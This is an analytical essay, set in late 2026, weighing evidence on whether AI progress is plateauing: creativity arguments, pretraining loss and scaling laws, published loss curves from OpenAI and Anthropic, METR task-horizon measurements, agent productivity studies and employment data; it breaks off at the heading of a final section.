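New algorithms are almost as easy to check as mathematics, since a program can test whether they are correct and how fast they run. But a result can pass a check without being useful. One October result shows that matrices can be multiplied in about $n^{9/4}$ steps, but Xie notes that the proof gives no practical algorithm. Aaronson puts the new running time for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, at about $n(\log n)^{0.9999999999999}$. This breaks a barrier from the 1960s, but the speedup is too small for users to notice.

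Protein designs are checked by laboratory experiments, which take far longer than running Lean. In November OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. UA.News, summarising a report in Nature, said that about 11% of the designs bound to their targets. Specialised biology models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. The result still shows that language models can help produce useful new designs in fields without instant checking.

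Writing and humour can only be judged by human taste, and the evidence on language models is mixed. In *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Chakrabarty and colleagues had experts apply 14 tests of creativity to short stories. Professionals' stories passed three to ten times as many tests as stories by language models. But in *How funny is ChatGPT?* (2024), Gorenz and Schwarz found that readers rated GPT-3.5's jokes at least as funny as those of ordinary people, and its mock headlines about as funny as those of The Onion, a satirical newspaper with professional writers. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

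### Cropley's formula

David Cropley, who studies creativity at the University of South Australia, argues that a language model can never be more creative than an average person. His paper in the Journal of Creative Behavior, *The Cat Sat on the …?* (2025), starts from the common view that a creative product must be both effective and novel, and multiplies the two. For a language model, he takes a word's effectiveness to be its probability $p$, given the words before it, and its novelty to be the rest:

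$$C = E \times N = p\,(1-p) \le 0.25$$

If "mat" has a probability of 0.9 after "the cat sat on the", it scores 0.09. A word with a probability of 0.01 scores about 0.01. The highest possible score is 0.25, at $p = 0.5$. Cropley places 0.25 at the boundary between everyday and professional creativity on a scale from 0 to 1.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on treating probable words as effective ones. A model can give a high probability to a false step in a proof and a low probability to the step that solves the problem. In mathematics, a proof is effective if it is valid, and a valid proof can also be highly novel. If we score the Unique Games gadget this way, both factors and their product can be close to 1.

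The formula also scores single words, although people judge the originality of whole works. If every word of a 1,000-word text has a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole text is $0.9^{1000}$, or about $10^{-46}$. The formula would then rate the whole text as almost perfectly novel and almost completely ineffective, whether the story is great or dull. The calculation also applies to human writing. A good enough predictor could assign a probability to each word of a person's novel, and none of those words could score above 0.25 either. Cropley's comparison with professionals works only because he rates the professionals on a scale where effectiveness and novelty can both be high.

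The formula describes a real tradeoff when a model picks likely words and nothing tests the result. Always choosing the most probable word tends to produce bland text, and adding randomness makes the text more surprising but less coherent. Someone who asks a chatbot for a slogan and takes the first answer may well get average work. The tradeoff weakens when a system can write many candidates and judge them by something other than their probability, to an extent that depends on how good that judgement is.

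## Whether pretraining gains have slowed

The probabilities that Cropley used to score creativity also provide the main measure of pretraining. A developer gives the model some text that it hasn't seen and checks what probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads "I really like", and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". If $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th token in a text of $N$ tokens, the pretraining loss is

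$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

A token with a probability of 25% contributes 1.39 to the average loss, and one at 50% contributes 0.69, so a lower average is better. If the average stopped falling no matter how much companies spent, that would support the plateau argument even without a theorem about what transformers can't do.

### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts the loss from the amount of computation $C$:

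$$L(C) = E + a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

$E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The constants $a$ and $\alpha$ come from the fit. In 2020, OpenAI researchers estimated $\alpha$ at about 0.05, with $E$ set to zero. Ten times as much computation then multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89. A model with a loss of 2.00 would improve to 1.78 with ten times the computation, 1.59 with a hundred times and 1.42 with a thousand times. Halving the loss would take $2^{20}$ times the computation, or about a million times as much.

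To cut its models' loss by 11% every year, a company would therefore have to use ten times as much computation each year. Even then, the absolute drop in loss would shrink each year (0.22, 0.19, 0.17). Once the company couldn't afford the next tenfold increase, progress would slow, even though the architecture was no worse than before.

The formula applies to a fixed way of training. Better methods or better data can lower the whole curve, which has the same effect as using more computation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. "Models" here includes the architecture, the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and similar choices. At this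 scale, most of the gains didn't depend on changing the architecture. The runs used at most $10^{19}$ operations, a ten-millionth of the number in a $10^{26}$-operation run, so the split may be different for the largest models.

### Why loss is not the same as usefulness

Loss is an average over every token, including easy ones such as closing brackets. Suppose a program has 1,000 tokens, ten of which determine whether it works, and a model gives each of those ten a probability of 10%. Making every token about 2.2% more probable would lower the loss by about 0.022. So would raising the ten important tokens from 10% to 90% and leaving the other 990 unchanged. But the first change leaves the model with almost no chance of getting all ten right, while the second raises that chance from one in ten billion to about 35%.

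Loss also doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who helped discover the scaling laws, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. He considers it an excellent research tool, partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

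### The slowdown of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, news reports described disappointment inside the leading AI companies. OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had reportedly improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. In December, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, told an AI conference that pretraining as we know it would end. He compared data to a fossil fuel, because computers keep getting faster but there is only one internet.

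A report that "scaling has slowed" can mean that the loss fell less than scaling laws predicted, or that it fell as predicted but the model was less useful than developers had hoped. Only the first would contradict the scaling laws, and outsiders couldn't tell which had happened.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) called it the company's "largest and best model for chat yet". In The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"*, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, presented the model as an answer to critics who doubted that larger models would keep improving. But Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) said that pretraining had begun to offer diminishing returns, and The Decoder noted that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much smaller model, did better in many areas.

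GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Many users had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 but thought they got an ordinary update. This reaction seemed like good evidence of the diminishing returns that forecasters such as Ruthenis had predicted that spring.

### OpenAI publishes its losses

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures that companies usually keep secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He wants companies to use the predictor's loss when they agree on safety standards.

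The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of training. Weights & Biases, which sells tools for training AI, says in its account of GPT-4.5 that such private data is useful because models trained on the internet have often seen public test questions or close variants. A high score on a public test may therefore reflect memory.

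Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. So the slowdown reports were right about pretraining at OpenAI, and nearly all progress there in those years came from reasoning and from training after pretraining. The loss fell quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards.

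In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

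Scaling laws would lead us to expect progress to slow, since each equal multiplication of computation lowers loss by less. But part of the steep fall in loss is recovery, because GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, scored about the same as GPT-4.5 had a year or so earlier, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. Loss fell from 0.876 for GPT-4.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, a drop of 0.115 in 21 months, or about 0.066 a year. Measured from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's previous best model, the improvement is therefore about three times the old rate rather than seven, which is still a clear acceleration.

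The data have other weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Raschka mentions that developers can benefit from adjusting how much code they include in the training data. A model trained on more code would predict OpenAI's code better without necessarily getting better at anything else.

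A change in how models split text into tokens could also distort the curve. If the logarithms for a file add up to 900 and the file has 1,000 tokens, the loss is 0.90. If a newer model splits the same file into 900 longer tokens and the total stays the same, its loss is 1.00, although it predicts the file equally well. OpenAI changed its tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the figures are corrected for this. If they aren't, models improved somewhat during the flat stretch, but the fall in 2026 would need a different explanation.

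### Similar loss, different ability

To compare loss with ability, Kaplan used Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores on many tests into one number. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, lists his figures for OpenAI's models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
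|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

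The table also shows that Chen and his critics were both partly right about GPT-4.5. The larger pretraining run lowered the loss, and without written reasoning the model scored ten points higher than GPT-4o. But adding reasoning to an older base model raised the score by more than twice as much, presumably at a much lower cost.

The index also helps explain the reaction to GPT-5. Epoch sets its scale so that GPT-5 scores 150. If Anthropic's version of the scale roughly matches Epoch's, GPT-5 was over 20 points better than GPT-4o but only about one point better than o3, which had come out four months earlier. Anyone who had used o3 had already seen most of the improvement.

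*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A flat loss is therefore poor evidence of a plateau, because a model built on the same pretrained base can keep improving.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the size of this effect using reasoning models whose weights are public. Among models with the same pretraining loss, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured the loss on code, web text or a mixture. On this estimate, progress would continue at about half speed if pretraining stopped improving. He isn't sure that the estimate applies to the leading closed models, or that later training could keep up that pace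 if it were the only way to improve.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic published its models' losses on 4 December. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, Claude 3 Opus had 0.295 a year later, and Claude Mythos Preview had 0.250 in April 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, had 0.237, and the company's best unreleased model had 0.225 in November.

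机器之心 describes Anthropic's loss curve as clearly steeper in 2026. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then at about 0.043 a year, roughly double, from Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model. Among released models alone, the fall is less steep. Techkoll reports that METR also sees a faster fall in 2026 but finds the acceleration less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

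### Why other measures show no break in 2026

If the loss began to fall several times faster in February 2026, we might expect scores on tests of ability to start rising faster too. According to Techkoll, neither Epoch's index nor METR's own capability index shows such a change at that time. On 5 December three METR researchers suggested an explanation, in a note that had less review than METR's usual reports. They think models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A model that makes better use of a long chain of thought can score higher even if its base has hardly changed.

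On this account, OpenAI's gains before 2026 came mostly from better use of written reasoning, and more of its gains in 2026 came from better base models. If one source of progress slowed while the other sped up, total progress could follow a straight line. The table fits the pre-2026 claim well, but nobody has yet measured how much base models contributed in 2026. There may also be a more mundane explanation. The index's units depend on the statistics used to build it, so there is no reason to expect equal falls in loss to produce equal gains in points.

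### What made the loss fall faster

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI fixed a problem with its pretraining. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it succeeded, in about March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and then quickly scale up several more times on hardware it already had. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the resulting model, code-named Spud, as the product of two years of research. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis to beat and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out.

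If this catch-up explanation is right, the fall in loss will slow once the backlog is used up. It hadn't slowed by November, when OpenAI had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732, which is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's. At the old rate, a drop of that size would have taken more than a year.

Better algorithms and data must be part of any explanation, including gw's. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, often far fewer. Kaplan says that better algorithms now account for most of the growth in ability. The largest training runs may therefore matter less than outsiders assumed, although companies still need enormous amounts of computation for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

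It is harder to tell whether AI found those improvements. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

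The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different reading in a recent entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores on Epoch's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents, which weren't yet good enough. The growth of Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have reached large-scale reinforcement learning later. This is a good objection to the evidence from capability scores, but it doesn't directly explain a falling pretraining loss, which developers measure before reinforcement learning begins.

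Catch-up looks like the best explanation for most of OpenAI's break from its trend. Both companies had strong AI systems to help with research in 2026, so if that help were the main cause, Anthropic's loss should have broken from its trend about as sharply, but it didn't. The faster fall in loss among Anthropic's unreleased models may be an early sign that AI is speeding up research, but it's based on only a few data points. Pachocki expects the larger effect to come later. Lorica reports that he thinks a burst of advances in training algorithms, with AI contributing to the discoveries, could come as early as 2027.

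### Is scaling running out?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined whether capabilities had been improving faster, not whether loss had been falling. It used four measures: the Epoch index, METR's estimate of the length of tasks AI can complete, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date, and checked how well each predicted the next six months.

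Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fitted the three best overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also fitted well, so Epoch couldn't determine the exact growth rate.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch warns that progress on other kinds of tasks may not have sped up as much, which is close to Ruthenis's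 worry about reinforcement learning.

Stanford's AI100 study asks a panel of experts to assess AI every five years. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), the panel wrote in November that scaling had driven the main advances of the past five years but was running short of new, high-quality data. The panel also found that the computation for leading models costs too much.

These findings are compatible because they concern different things. The AI100 panel discusses the data and money that scaling uses up, Epoch measures what finished models can do, and OpenAI's figures measure how well unfinished models predict code. Ability can rise faster even as data and money become scarce, if developers use both better. The panel expects them to do so in the next phase by relying on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason, so its pessimism about scaling isn't a forecast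 that AI will level off.

The panel's warning about data is plausible if the panel meant fresh human text, but Patel and Han's small experiments suggest that selecting and cleaning data has mattered a lot. McCandlish's disclosure also weakens the panel's point about cost, at least for single training runs. The panel wrote that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it, and OpenAI published its losses twelve days after the report appeared.

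Future pretraining losses may be harder to interpret. In late November, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Pachocki has proposed that companies agree not to go below certain losses until they can monitor their models better. Kaplan warns that under such a limit, a company could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost. If the curves flatten in 2027, forecasters will have to check whether companies were unable to lower their losses further or chose not to.

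## Software and research work: assistance or replacement

Pretraining loss and test scores measure what models can do, but premise (2) of the plateau argument is about jobs. Software and AI research are good fields in which to test that premise, because people there started using agents early and can check much of the output automatically.

### Where assistance ends

Whether an agent assists or replaces someone depends on who sets the task, who checks the result, and how many hours of skilled work the same output still takes. An agent that writes one function on request assists a programmer. If it reads a customer's complaint, decides what to change and ships the fix without anyone reading the code, it has replaced the programmer for that job. Most real use falls between these cases, so the hours of skilled work still needed are the most useful measure.

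Suppose a task would take a person $T$ hours. An agent succeeds at it with probability $p$, and explaining the task and checking the result takes the person $k$ hours. If the person redoes every failed task, the average human time is

$$k + (1-p)\,T$$

Delegating saves time whenever $k$ is less than $pT$. For a three-hour task with a 46% success rate and half an hour of explaining and checking, the average human time is 2.12 hours. The same output then takes 29% fewer human hours, even though the agent fails more than half the time and a skilled person handles every task. Assistance can eliminate jobs this way, as in Ruthenis's example of the senior programmer who no longer needs a team of juniors. But if cheaper software led customers to order 50% more of it, total human hours would be 6% higher than before delegation. We therefore can't tell from employment alone whether AI has replaced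 people at particular tasks.

### How long a task agents can finish

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon, the best-known measure of how far agents have come. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time $t$, which we can write as

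$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The 50% time horizon is $h$, because the chance of success is one half when $t = h$. The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With $\beta = 1$ and a horizon of eight hours, an agent would succeed at 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent works by itself. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed at another third, so retrying would often not have helped.

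The table combines estimates that METR (2026) published in January with later ones for the last two models. METR has since corrected a modelling mistake that affected its measurements, so the January figures are approximate.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
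| o3, April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | about a work week | |

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. In January, METR estimated a doubling every 89 days for models released since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about that estimate, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 as companies ran out of room to scale up reinforcement learning. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by November the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. That is somewhat slower than the January estimate but still about twice as fast as the 2019–2025 trend.

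Forecasters who followed the trend closely were still too cautious. In January, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already called her software forecasts much too conservative. If a work week is 40 hours, the November result was at the upper end of her range.

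These results count against Ruthenis's view that the reasoning horizon becomes steeply harder to extend. When he wrote *A Bear Case*, the best measured horizon was about an hour. But the results cover only tasks with clear instructions and an automatic check, where he expected reinforcement learning to work best.

The trend is more reliable than the precise numbers. METR had measured human completion times for only five of the 31 longest tasks in its January set and used estimates for the rest. By May it warned that the set couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

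The human comparison also favors the agents, because METR's testers are new to each task and a regular employee who knows the project would often be faster. METR says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people and have goals that no program can score.

### Work that someone has to accept

Code that passes every automated test can still be unwelcome, for example because it is hard to read or breaks the project's conventions. In March 2026, METR asked open-source maintainers to judge code changes that recent agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. METR's *Notes* report that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The agents had no chance to respond to criticism, as a human contributor would, so the finding shows how much test scores can overstate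 usefulness but doesn't measure what agents could achieve with feedback.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, applies a similar standard to freelance work. Its 240 projects come from fields such as architecture, animation, game design and data analysis, and took people almost 29 hours on average. Human judges compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. At first, the best agent succeeded on six projects (2.5%). This contrasted sharply with the two-to-four-hour horizons of the time, though the result predates every model released in 2026.

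A more recent test gives sceptics better evidence. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. One small organisation's tasks can't represent all skilled work, but the test used the strongest public models and the standard an employer would care about.

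METR added similar tasks in its own November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at another judgement task, scoring philosophical arguments. But the designs have improved. METR rated the best recent ones, such as those by Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

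### Do agents make people faster?

In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. It randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to be done with or without AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed they had been about 20% faster.

By the earlier formula, the time the developers spent writing instructions, waiting and fixing the AI's code must have exceeded the time it saved. This is most likely for people who know a project thoroughly, because they would do the task quickly themselves and notice many faults in the agent's version. The trial was a good reason to doubt claims about productivity in early 2025, but it provided little evidence about later models.

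According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a follow-up found that newer models did speed developers up, but METR couldn't say by how much. Some developers refused to take part or withheld certain tasks because they didn't want to do that work without AI, so the tasks that remained were the ones on which AI helped least. Many developers had also begun running several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret.

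In a pilot, METR avoided the first problem by giving everyone AI but assigning the model at random. Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times from the newer model alone. The pilot didn't compare either group with people working without AI, and it used a single task that is easy to score.

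### What the laboratories report

AI companies have the best models, know how to use them, and have a strong incentive to automate their own research. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines such an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, so the system counts as assistance by the first two tests above.

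OpenAI's figures for October are more informative because they cover work that its researchers delegated. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the gain may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

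If we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, far below METR's work week. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) similarly compares the companies' internal records with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, extrapolated from METR's data. That estimate is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam compares estimates for the same models.

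Naam is right that METR's horizon is not the length of job an employer can hand over to an agent. But an 80% threshold is very strict for real work. If one delegated task in ten is impossible as described, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If one in five is impossible, even a perfect worker would reach only 80%. A fair comparison would require data on how often people succeed at the same tasks with the same instructions.

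Task length also explains less of the failure than we might expect. If longer tasks failed only because small errors add up, doubling the length should have cut success from 46% to about 21%, but success fell only to 35%. Researchers may have been choosier about the long tasks they delegated. The kind of work clearly mattered, though. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

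The Rundown AI also describes a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, in which the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. This is close to a direct measure of replacement, since it suggests that a team of ten might prefer to be a team of six with agents, but the trade was hypothetical. Interviewees also complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra.

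Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. In one example, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired and tested it, and asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Anthropic weighted each task by the time it would take a person, but the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

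Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, according to an October securities filing by the company that Infobae reported. Writing code is only part of an engineer's job, so this figure overstates how much of the work Claude has replaced. If engineers used to spend half their time writing code, and checking Claude's code takes 30% as long as writing it would have, the same output still needs about 69% of the original hours. Anthropic had earlier reported that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In an argument published by METR, Thomas Kwa calculated that this implied individual researchers were more than twice as productive, which is a large gain but far less than eightfold.

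Google DeepMind's account was more modest. Decrypt reported in October that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Anthropic's 90% and Google's 88% are compatible, because a person can steer a change without typing any of it.

### How much faster is AI research?

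METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before implies a larger effect on researchers, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better methods and from more computation. If methods improve at a rate $m$ and computation grows at a rate $c$, their combined effect grows at $m+c$. To double that total while $c$ stays the same, methods have to improve faster by a factor of

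$$\frac{2(m+c)-c}{m} = 2+\frac{c}{m}$$

With $c$ equal to half of $m$, the factor is 2.5. Researchers also need computation for experiments, and AI doesn't supply it. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so effective labour has to rise by a factor of $2.5^2$, or about six. Cotra arrives at a factor of roughly ten after allowing for uncertainty and for easy ideas running out.

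If this is right, Anthropic's researchers are doing about ten days of work in a day, which would make the plateau argument look very weak in the field where AI can help most. Staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. But developers in METR's 2025 trial also felt faster when they were slower, and the calculation depends heavily on how much experiments limit research. Most of the evidence is also secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

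### Jobs and productivity in late 2026

None of this has yet produced a visible collapse in employment. HRD America put US unemployment at 4.0% in November, although hiring had stalled and payrolls shrank by 6,000. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that companies blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. Companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or say nothing when they stop hiring juniors.

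Productivity figures also show no dramatic change. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of gains from AI "debatable and not large". In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

These figures rule out mass replacement so far. They don't show whether the models are capable of it, because only a quarter of US businesses use AI at all, according to Fortune, though the share is above 60% in computing and publishing. A national average combines firms that have reorganised around agents with many more that haven't tried one.

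### Why able systems can spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explain slow change without assuming that AI will level off. They argue that technology affects society when people deploy it, and that many steps separate a new ability from its effects. Many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, in organisations, laws and institutions, so better models won't remove them automatically. They think this would hold even if AI began to improve itself. They also warned that readers who had moved towards their view because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood that view.

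Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they rearranged the whole factory, which took decades. A software company may similarly need to rewrite its tests and documentation, and change who approves what, before agents can do much without supervision. Without continual learning, agents don't acquire the unwritten knowledge of a long-serving employee, so the company has to do more of this preparation and the delay is longer.

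Occasional mistakes slow adoption even when an agent is usually right. Suppose an agent saves $200 of labour on each task but makes an unnoticed mistake 1% of the time, and each such mistake costs $50,000. The mistakes cost $500 per task on average, so the company loses $300 per task if its employees never make the same mistake, and breaks even if they make it 0.6% of the time. A company with good tests and backups can use the same agent profitably because it catches most mistakes while they are still cheap to fix.

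Someone must also take responsibility for the work. An engineer who approves a design or an accountant who signs an audit can lose a licence or face a lawsuit, but a model can't. As long as the law or a client requires a responsible person, that person will want to check the result, which takes some of the time the model saved. Even if a model never made a mistake, people would still check its work, at least until they had good reason to trust it.

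Agents can also be expensive. OpenAI valued its median researcher's agent use at $2,400 a day at list prices. At the $150 an hour that METR uses for skilled labour, that would pay for two eight-hour days of a person's time. This may be worthwhile for a company racing to build the next model, but not for an ordinary software firm.

Narayanan and Kapoor's account works best for hospitals, banks and government offices. It explains less about the AI companies, which can reorganise quickly, run their own models below list price and accept mistakes in experiments. If outside obstacles alone held agents back, these companies should already have handed far more of their research over to them. The agents' continuing need for human direction at these companies is therefore better evidence of missing ability than slow adoption elsewhere is.

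### What a limit on ability would look like

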